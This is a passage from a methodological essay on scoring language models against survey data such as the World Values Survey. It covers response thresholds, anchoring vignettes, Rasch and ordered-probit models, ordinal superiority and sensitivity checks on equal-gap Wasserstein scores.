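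Kaiser and Lepinteur looked for this hidden variation. In their surveys, people rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then said where they stood within the answer they had chosen. Regressions on the whole-number answers and on the finer ones gave nearly identical coefficients. This is good evidence that the problem is small on an eleven-point scale, but it may be larger on a four-point item, where each answer covers a wider range. The finer scale also stopped at 10, so it couldn't show whether some of the people at the top were far happier than others, and the voucher reversal depends on that part of the line.

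### The same opinion, different answers

Differing thresholds are a more serious problem for benchmarks, because they can mislead even when no differences are hidden within the categories. Suppose two people feel equally strongly about religion, at 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If one calls anything above 7 "very important" and the other uses the phrase only above 8.5, the first will answer "very important" and the second "rather important".

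If whole countries differ in this way, every test in the previous sections can give the wrong result. In the following invented example, people in country A and a model switch to a higher answer at opinion levels 2, 4 and 7, while people in country B switch at 3, 5.5 and 8.5. Opinions are spread evenly over the range shown.

| | Range of opinions | "Very important" | "Very" or "rather important" | Anything but "not at all important" |
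|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0 to 10 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Country B | 0.5 to 10.5 | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| Model | 0.5 to 10.5 | 35% | 65% | 85% |

Religion matters slightly more to people in B than to people in A, but A's answers rate it as more important at every cut point. The model's opinions are identical to B's. Its cumulative shares differ from A's by 0.05 at each cut point and from B's by 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, so it passes the strict test for being nearer to A, whether the score uses averages or the Wasserstein distance. That result holds under every recoding, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model's opinions are nearer to A's.

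Merging the answers into two categories doesn't help either. A yes-or-no question has no unequal gaps between answers, but people can still differ in where they set the threshold between yes and no.

Bond and Lang tested whether thresholds differ between countries, using the four-answer happiness question in Wave 6 of the World Values Survey. They set the first two thresholds to 0 and 1 in every country, fitted a bell curve to each country's answers, and compared the third threshold, above which people call themselves "very happy". They clearly rejected the hypothesis that this threshold is the same in every country. Mexico, Colombia and Nigeria, all among the five happiest countries by this method, were among the ten with the lowest third thresholds. Qatar had the second-highest third threshold but still ranked eighth for happiness.

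This test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each country, and the happiness ranking itself is very sensitive to that assumption. Nigeria ranks fifth of 59 countries with bell curves, first if happiness is about as skewed as American wealth, and last if the skew runs the other way. A country can also appear to have an unusual threshold because its people's happiness doesn't follow a bell curve. The test also misses some differences, because it fixes the first two thresholds and so can detect only uneven spacing. If people in one country had lower standards for every answer, they would look happier and the test would not detect the difference.

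### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a partial remedy, the anchoring vignette. An interviewer describes an invented person, say someone who prays at home most days but attends services only on holidays, and asks how important religion is in that person's life. Respondents choose from the same four answers they use for themselves. Since everyone hears the same description, different ratings suggest different thresholds. An analyst can compare people by whether they place themselves above or below the invented person. This works if respondents understand the description the same way and judge the invented person by the standards they apply to themselves.

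A researcher could give a model the same vignettes. If it rated the churchgoer's religion as "very important" where most Germans said "rather important", the researcher would need to adjust the model's own answers before comparing them with Germans' answers. This would require human ratings of the vignettes from every country in the benchmark. It would also require assuming that a model places itself on the scale the way it places other people, which is doubtful because the model has no description of its own life to read when it answers about religion, as it does when it rates a vignette.

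### How models rate text

The closest thing to a vignette study of models is a study of hate speech ratings. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, rated some of the same comments using the same questions and answer options.

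Sachdeva and Boudol analysed the ratings with a Rasch model, which separates the thing rated from the person or machine rating it:

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

The left side compares the chance of answer *k* with the chance of the answer just below it. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hateful a comment has to be for that question to apply, and τ*ₖ* is the threshold for the step up to answer *k*. The rater's severity, α, raises or lowers how hateful a comment must be to get each answer. To compare models with people, the researchers kept the comment and question values estimated from people's ratings, then estimated each model's severity on 70 comments, each with over 200 human ratings.

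All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52).

A benchmark could correct for a difference in severity with one number per model, but severity was not the only difference. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the answers departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected, and were mostly less ready to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Severity also depended on the prompt. Asking the ten questions in reverse order made four of the models significantly more severe, and nearly halved GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the next higher answer. A correction estimated from one set of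 questions might therefore fail on another.

When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the models' own ratings of up to 5,990 comments, the thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one answer to each of these questions is never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment, so the questions effectively have fewer answers than are printed. Disordered thresholds alone don't set models apart from people, who had similar trouble. The human version of the scale merges answers on eight of the ten questions. Despite the differences, scales built from human and model ratings put the comments in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

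Changing the scale can also change a model's ratings. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 27B, rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed only whole numbers or any number, and were either centred on 0 or started at 0 or 1. After all ratings were converted to a range of 0 to 1, changing one of these features moved a text's score by about 0.10 on average. With the range divided into low, middle and high, about a fifth of texts changed category. Detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference.

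Rounding explains part of the shift that Jo and colleagues observed when they switched between the two number formats. If scores are evenly spread, rounding them to three points moves them by 0.125 on average, which is most of the 0.146 observed on three-point scales. On 21-point scales, rounding would account for only about 0.013 of the observed 0.078. The rest could come from different use of the scale or from randomness in the models' output.

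Toxicity ratings were the least stable, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category. On scales centred on 0, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it was meant to be the middle. People react to the numbers too. Jo and colleagues cite an experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. The risk for a benchmark is showing people and models different scales, as WorldValuesBench does when it replaces four worded answers with the numbers 1 to 4.

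Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, varied the answer format more drastically. They gave three older OpenAI models two business plans and the proposition that plan A was better than plan B. Each model responded 20 times with yes or no, 20 times on a five-point scale and 20 times with a probability from 0 to 100. The reasoning model o4-mini was fairly consistent across formats. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered no when limited to yes or no, but its answers leaned towards yes in the other two formats. A single opinion with fixed thresholds can't produce this pattern, so either the model's threshold moved with the format or its answers didn't reflect a stable opinion of the plans. The test used only one proposition, so it can't show how common this is.

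### Survey questions put to models

If people and models rate the same comment differently for hatefulness, they must differ in how they read it or how they use the scale, because the comment is equally hateful whoever reads it. But when a model and a German respondent give different answers about the importance of religion, they may differ in opinion, in their thresholds for choosing each answer, or in both, and the answers alone can't show which. The rating studies show that models can use scales differently from people, but they don't measure how large the difference is on the World Values Survey.

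*Measuring the Machine* (2026) put World Values Survey questions to models in 6 to 20 wordings each and found that the models favoured some answer labels over others with similar meanings. They preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and tended to avoid "rather important", whatever the question. On the religion question, a model that avoids "rather important" will look more divided or more extreme than it would with another label, depending on which neighbouring answers it gives instead.

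In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated respondents answered numerical questions about retirement. Their answers bunched at a few values when they had to choose a multiple of 10 from 0 to 100, and were distributed more smoothly when they could give any number in that range. The averages were too low in both formats. The answer format can therefore affect both the shape of a distribution and its distance from people's answers, even though it has nothing to do with attitudes to retirement.

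### Whether there is an opinion to measure

The threshold picture assumes that a respondent has an opinion before choosing an answer. This is a reasonable simplification for people, but researchers have evidence both for and against it for models.

Some results suggest a stable disposition. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations moral questions about healthcare, ten times in each condition. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time, far more than chance would produce on five- or seven-point scales. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters who had to choose between showing their real feelings and two ways of managing them. The links between personality and strategy stayed largely the same when ratings from 1 to 5 replaced the forced choice. For example, conscientious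 characters showed their real feelings less in both formats.

Repetition is weak evidence of an opinion, though, because a habit of picking a certain label would also produce repetition. The characters' personalities came from the prompt, so their consistency shows that GPT-5.4 can follow a description in two formats but doesn't show that it has views of its own.

Other results suggest that models' answers depend mainly on the form of the question. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) measured the same traits with direct ratings and with short scenarios. Models that scored high on a trait by one method were no more likely than others to score high by the other, with an average correlation of −0.07. Noisy sampling doesn't explain this, because scores from repeated answers and scores from internal probabilities correlated at 0.999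 for the seven models whose probabilities were available. The direct ratings were very precise, but they measured something different from the scenarios. *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers became close to random after they corrected for the order and labelling of the options. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing a prompt's tone can also move a model a long way on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

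The evidence doesn't settle the matter for models in general. A model may have a stable position on abortion but none on how important leisure is in its life. Researchers can check whether a model has a stable position on a question by asking it in several formats and seeing whether the answers fall on the same side.

Many claims concern only the survey answers and don't depend on an underlying opinion. If a company wants a model to stand in for survey respondents, the model should reproduce the answers people would give, including any effects of their thresholds. Similarly, a model's prediction of how many Germans will say "rather important" can be checked against their answers alone. Differing thresholds are not a problem for these claims, though the gaps between answers still affect any distance score.

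Claims that a model holds American values, or is more religious than Germans, are justified only if the model has an opinion and its thresholds for choosing each answer are similar to people's. The same is true of claims that training has changed a model's values. After training on survey answers, a model's alignment score with a country may rise because its position has changed or because it has learned how people there use the scale. To tell these apart, a researcher could test whether the model has also moved towards that country on tasks without an answer scale, such as giving advice on the same issues.

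## Scoring methods that need only the order of answers

A benchmark can avoid assuming how far apart the answers are by using only their order. Several statistics do this, but each lacks something that an average or a Wasserstein distance provides, and some fail when a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

### Shares at the cut points

The most complete option is to publish the difference in cumulative share at every cut point:

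$$D(k)=F_{\text{model}}(k)-F_{\text{country}}(k)$$

Anyone with these differences and the survey data can rebuild the model's distribution, choose a set of gaps between answers and calculate any of the usual scores, so no information is lost. But a ten-point question gives nine numbers per country, and a benchmark can't rank models on hundreds of them without a rule for combining them. Small differences are also hard to detect in small samples. With 100 answers from a model, a share of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is large compared with a true difference of 6 points, like the one between Americans and Germans at the third cut point of the religion question.

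Using a single cut point *c* gives one number per question, the share of answers above it:

$$1-F(c)$$

Rystrøm and colleagues split the answers on 35 survey topics at the middle of each scale. When prompted in Dutch, five of their six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion, while none leaned toward the United States when prompted in Portuguese. But they compared models with countries by rank correlation, which ignores the level of support, so a model 20 percentage points more favourable than the Dutch on every topic would still correlate perfectly with them.

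The choice of cut point matters a lot on some of these topics. For ten of the 35, respondents rate how justifiable something is on a scale from 1 to 10, where the middle falls between 5 and 6. On divorce, 25% of American respondents chose 5. Many of them may have meant "in between", but this rule counts them as opposed. Moving the cut point down by one would add 25 percentage points to the share in favour and could easily change where divorce ranks among the topics.

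Neutral answers cause a related problem. Rystrøm and colleagues count a neutral person as not in favour, but they calculate a model's score from its "pro" and "con" replies alone. If 40% of answers are for, 40% against and 20% neutral, the score is 0.40 for people and 0.50 for a model.

### Medians and the largest difference

The median is the lowest category *k* with

$$F(k)\ge 0.5$$

The median can change even when the most common answer doesn't. In the Bangladeshi answers on army rule, "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, but it was the median only in 1996. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that recoding can't change how groups rank by their medians.

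Medians are coarse, though, because opinion can shift a long way without moving the median, and then a shift of one percentage point can move it a whole category. Measuring the distance between medians also requires an assumption about the size of the gaps between categories. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares Likert answers by the absolute difference between medians, which treats a model two categories away as twice as far off as a model one category away. If only the order counts, medians can show which of two populations is closer to the model only when the populations aren't on opposite sides of it, as with single answers.

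The largest cumulative difference, or Kolmogorov distance, uses more of the distribution:

$$\max_k\,\bigl|F_{\text{model}}(k)-F_{\text{country}}(k)\bigr|$$

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports it alongside the Wasserstein distance in an audit of simulated survey respondents. The audit adds a ratio of standard deviations, because the models' most common failure is using a narrower band of the scale than people do. This ratio again depends on the numbers assigned to the categories.

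The table applies these measures to the invented model that always calls religion "rather important".

| Measure | Model | United States | Germany | Nearer country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share answering "very important" | 0% | 33% | 14% | Germany |
| Share answering "very" or "rather important" | 100% | 57% | 39% | United States |
| Share answering anything but "not at all important" | 100% | 80% | 74% | United States |
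| Median | Rather important | Rather important | Not very important | United States |
| Largest cumulative difference from the model | | 0.43 | 0.61 | United States |

Splitting the answers after "very important" would give the opposite result from splitting them in the middle. Neither result depends on the distances between answer options, but because the cut point can reverse the result, researchers should choose it before they see the responses.

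### Ordinal superiority

Ordinal superiority compares two groups by drawing one answer from each at random:

$$S=P(X>Y)-P(Y>X)$$

Ties count for neither side, so *S* runs from −1 to 1. If we pair random Americans with random Germans from the counts above, the American rates religion as more important in 49% of pairs, the German does in 27%, and they tie in 24%. *S* is therefore 0.22, with Americans rating religion higher. Some statisticians instead add half the probability of a tie to *P*(*X* > *Y*), as in *Median bias reduction in cumulative link models* (Gioia, Kenne Pagui and Salvan, 2020). That version runs from 0 to 1 and gives 0.61 here, but it carries the same information.

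Renumbering the answers can't change *S*, but there are gaps hidden inside it. With *p*(*k*) for the share of *Y*'s answers in category *k*, some algebra gives

$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\bigl[p(k)+p(k+1)\bigr]\bigl[F_Y(k)-F_X(k)\bigr]$$

This has the same form as a difference between two averages, where the gap between neighbouring answers depends on how common they are in group *Y*. There is no particular reason why popular answers should be further apart in opinion than rare ones. But the gaps come from the data, so a researcher can't adjust them to get a preferred result.

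*S* measures the direction of the difference between two distributions, but not how close they are. Suppose half a population calls religion "very important", half calls it "not at all important", and a model always says "rather important". *S* is then zero, although nobody in the population agrees with the model. *Combining Stochastic Tendency and Distribution Overlap Towards Improved Nonparametric Effect Measures* (2023) addresses this by adding a second index, which measures how much of one distribution falls within the range of the other.

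Rankings built from *S* can also go round in a circle. *Success-Odds* (2020) gives an example with three dice. The table shows how many of each die's six faces carry each number:

| Number on the face | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

D1 tends to beat D2, D2 tends to beat D3, and D3 tends to beat D1, each with *S* at about 0.14. Three countries' answers to a ten-point question could form the same cycle. *Rank-Based Procedures in Factorial Designs* (2016) avoids the cycle by comparing every group with one common reference distribution, which sets the hidden gaps between answers. The order of the groups then depends on the reference. The three dice tie when compared with a mixture of all three, but another reference could rank them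 differently. A benchmark that used the pooled answers of all its countries as the reference would have to keep that pool fixed from one release to the next.

### Cumulative probit and logit models

The ordered-probit model that Liddell and Kruschke recommend keeps more information by assuming that a continuous opinion lies behind each answer:

$$P(Y\le k)=\Phi(\tau_k-\mu)$$

Here *μ* is the group's average opinion, *τ*ₖ is the threshold between answers *k* and *k* + 1, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The logit version uses a slightly different curve and, according to Syiem and Velloso, usually gives similar results.

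The thresholds come from the cumulative shares. In an example from Syiem and Velloso, 10% of people give the lowest answer, and 10% of a standard bell curve lies below −1.28, so the first threshold is −1.28. If we set the American average on the religion question to 0, the cumulative American shares of 0.333, 0.572 and 0.800 give thresholds of −0.43, 0.18 and 0.84. Higher values mean religion matters less.

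The simplest version assumes that groups differ only in *μ*, so the shift in opinion from Americans to Germans should be the same at every cut point, but the German shares imply shifts of 0.65, 0.47 and 0.20. Letting the German spread differ mostly fixes this. An average of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.74 reproduce the first and third German shares exactly and predict 40% at the middle cut point, against an actual 39%. On these estimates, a randomly chosen German would care less about religion than a randomly chosen American in 62% of pairs, close to the 61% calculated directly from the answers.

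The statistical model therefore estimates the distances between thresholds instead of assuming them, but it has to assume that opinion follows a bell curve. A different curve would produce different distances. The unequal spreads are also a reason for caution, because they allowed Bond and Lang to reverse a ranking by stretching one end of the line. If people and language models have different thresholds, using one set for both will misplace the language model.

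One attraction of these models is greater sensitivity, but Syiem and Velloso's worked example is thin evidence for it. They re-analysed an experiment in which 102 people learned a puzzle in virtual reality under one of four conditions. The original analysis of averages found no significant differences on nine ratings of workload, whereas they found two with the ordered-probit model. However, with three comparisons on each of the nine ratings, chance alone would produce one or two significant differences at the 5% level.

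### When the model hardly varies its answers

A threshold estimate is less reliable when few answers fall on one side of it. When the same 102 people rated how useful the training was, only one chose the lowest answer. The threshold above that answer has a standard error of 0.44, compared with 0.24 for the threshold below the highest answer.

Language models often leave some answer categories nearly empty. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to questions about PCs and mobile devices. Even when the persona descriptions included relevant details, only about 1.3% of simulated answers were in the lowest category, less than a tenth of the human rate. Real people who had not used the internet in the past month chose the lowest category for 78% of their answers about PCs, compared with 17% for personas with the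 same description.

Completely empty categories are worse because, as Gioia and colleagues explain, an empty category at either end of the scale makes a threshold estimate infinite, and an empty one in the middle makes two estimates equal. They propose a correction that kept the estimates finite in all their simulations. The correction lets the software run, but when a model has never used a category, the finite estimate reflects the correction more than the data.

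Borrowing the thresholds from people doesn't solve the problem. If a model always answers "rather important" and is given the American thresholds and the same spread as Americans, its best-fitting position is −0.13, where the fitted curve predicts "rather important" only 24% of the time. If the spread can vary, the best-fitting spread shrinks to zero, and any position between −0.43 and 0.18 fits equally well. A model that always answers "very important" would be placed infinitely far down the scale.

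Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, where language models grade text on a five-point scale. A judge that gives only 3, 4 and 5 has two thresholds, while a judge that uses all five grades has four, so they compared the estimated quality of the texts instead of the thresholds. Katoch and colleagues also allow unequal thresholds when they rank models by judges' scores, and they add a term for each judge's severity. A values benchmark lacks a set of texts that both people and models have rated. Probit and logit models suit it best when the answers come from many personas or many related questions, because the answers then vary enough to fill the categories.

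### A sensitivity check for benchmarks

Researchers who want to keep a Wasserstein score can instead test how much it depends on the gaps. For the claim that a model is nearer to population A than to population B, the check would go like this:

1. Calculate A's lead with equal gaps, and save the cumulative shares for every question.
2. Compare the two populations' distances from the model at every cut point. If A is at least as near at all of them, or if its worst-case average lead is positive, no recoding can reverse the claim and the check is finished.
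3. Otherwise, find the least unequal gaps that produce a tie.
4. Compare those gaps with the evidence on how people space the answers.
5. Repeat the calculation on resampled human and model answers, to see how much the result owes to chance.

The third step has a simple solution for a single question, adapted from Kaiser and Lepinteur's result for regression coefficients. With Δ(*k*) for A's lead at cut point *k*, $\bar\Delta$ for its average and *V* for its variance, the gaps are

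$$g_k=\frac{1}{K-1}\left[1-\frac{\bar\Delta\,\bigl(\Delta(k)-\bar\Delta\bigr)}{V}\right]$$

The formula lengthens the gaps where A does badly and shortens those where it does well. If it produces a negative gap, a numerical solver is needed instead, but the problem is convex, so any local optimum the solver finds is also a global one.

For the model that always answers "rather important", the United States and Germany tie when the gaps are about 0.38, 0.29 and 0.32. The slider experiment can't rule out gaps this close to equal, but the ratings of importance labels are evidence against them.

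With many questions, a researcher can calculate how uneven the gaps would have to be if they were equally uneven, and as harmful to A as possible, on every question:

$$c^*=\frac{\sum_q \bar\Delta_q}{\sum_q \sqrt{(K_q-2)\,V_q}}$$

Here *c*\* is a value of the non-linearity cost *C*. If A leads by 0.01 on average and the square roots average 0.10, *c*\* is 0.10, and A's lead looks fragile. The *C* needed for a reversal is higher than *c*\* if any of the gaps would have to be negative. The spacing is also unlikely to hurt A on every question, so it makes sense to draw a few thousand random sets of gaps with a plausible *C* and report how often the claim reverses.

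The resampling in the last step matters because statistically weak results are also more sensitive to recoding. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that about 95% of estimates significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under any recoding. Estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost their significance under quite mild recodings.

### BeliefScope

Guo and Cui (2026) have already run a check of this kind in *BeliefScope*, though not on a values survey. They tested whether language models change their answers because of evidence or pressure. In one scenario, a model judges whether a patient should get antibiotics. The evidence is a lab culture showing harmful bacteria, and the pressure comes from a clinic director who expects a prescription today. The models answered in several formats, including a three-way choice (oppose, uncertain or support) and a five-level recommendation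 from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". Guo and Cui measured shifts in both by ordinal superiority, then subtracted the effect of pressure from the effect of evidence.

To test whether the spacing between answers mattered, they recalculated the difference with numeric codes for eight scenarios and two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the three-way choice, they fixed the ends at 0 and 1 and moved "uncertain" through 99 positions between them. For the recommendations, they tried 5,000 codings that kept the five levels in order. They also fitted cumulative logit models with a penalty that pulls the estimates toward zero. Evidence had the larger effect in every case, and all four 95% intervals from the logit models were above zero.

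Checking the differences at the four cut points would have shown whether any coding could reverse the sign, so the 5,000 codings weren't strictly necessary. Random codings can miss a reversal that needs extreme gaps between answers, although they show that no ordinary spacing causes one.

Other choices affected the results more than spacing did. In the main study, which had 36 scenarios, the difference for Qwen's recommendations was 0.298 with the model's original settings for generating answers and −0.224 with the settings Guo and Cui used to compare models. In the second case, pressure had the larger effect. Some models varied little when asked the three-way question three times under the same conditions. Qwen gave identical answers 97.9% of the time and Gemma3-12B 98.6%, compared with 48.6% for Llama3.1-8B.

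### Why keep equal gaps

None of these methods is an obvious replacement for the Wasserstein distance with equal gaps. That score is simple, and anyone can reproduce it from the published shares. If every team chose its own gaps, readers couldn't compare results between papers, and teams might be tempted to pick gaps that favour their own model.

Equal gaps are also a reasonable choice for someone who thinks the steps are uneven but doesn't know which are longer. If every arrangement of long and short gaps is equally likely, each gap has the same expected length. The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps with fixed weights, so its expected value is the score with equal gaps. This argument weakens when there is evidence about particular labels. For agreement scales without a middle option, ratings of the labels suggest that the step from "agree" to "disagree" is by far the longest, so a benchmark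 could reasonably report a second score that uses the measured gaps.

The strongest reason to keep some kind of distance measure is that it can give partial credit for near misses. Merzlyakova and colleagues include the Wasserstein distance because it is sensitive to the order of answers. Giving partial credit requires deciding how much credit a near miss should get, and the easiest rule to explain is to treat the gaps between adjacent answers as equal.

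Researchers should state the rule as a convention and report what would overturn the result. For the running example, they could write: "With equal gaps, the model is nearer to the United States than to Germany by 0.017 of the scale. Gaps of 0.38, 0.29 and 0.32 would produce a tie."
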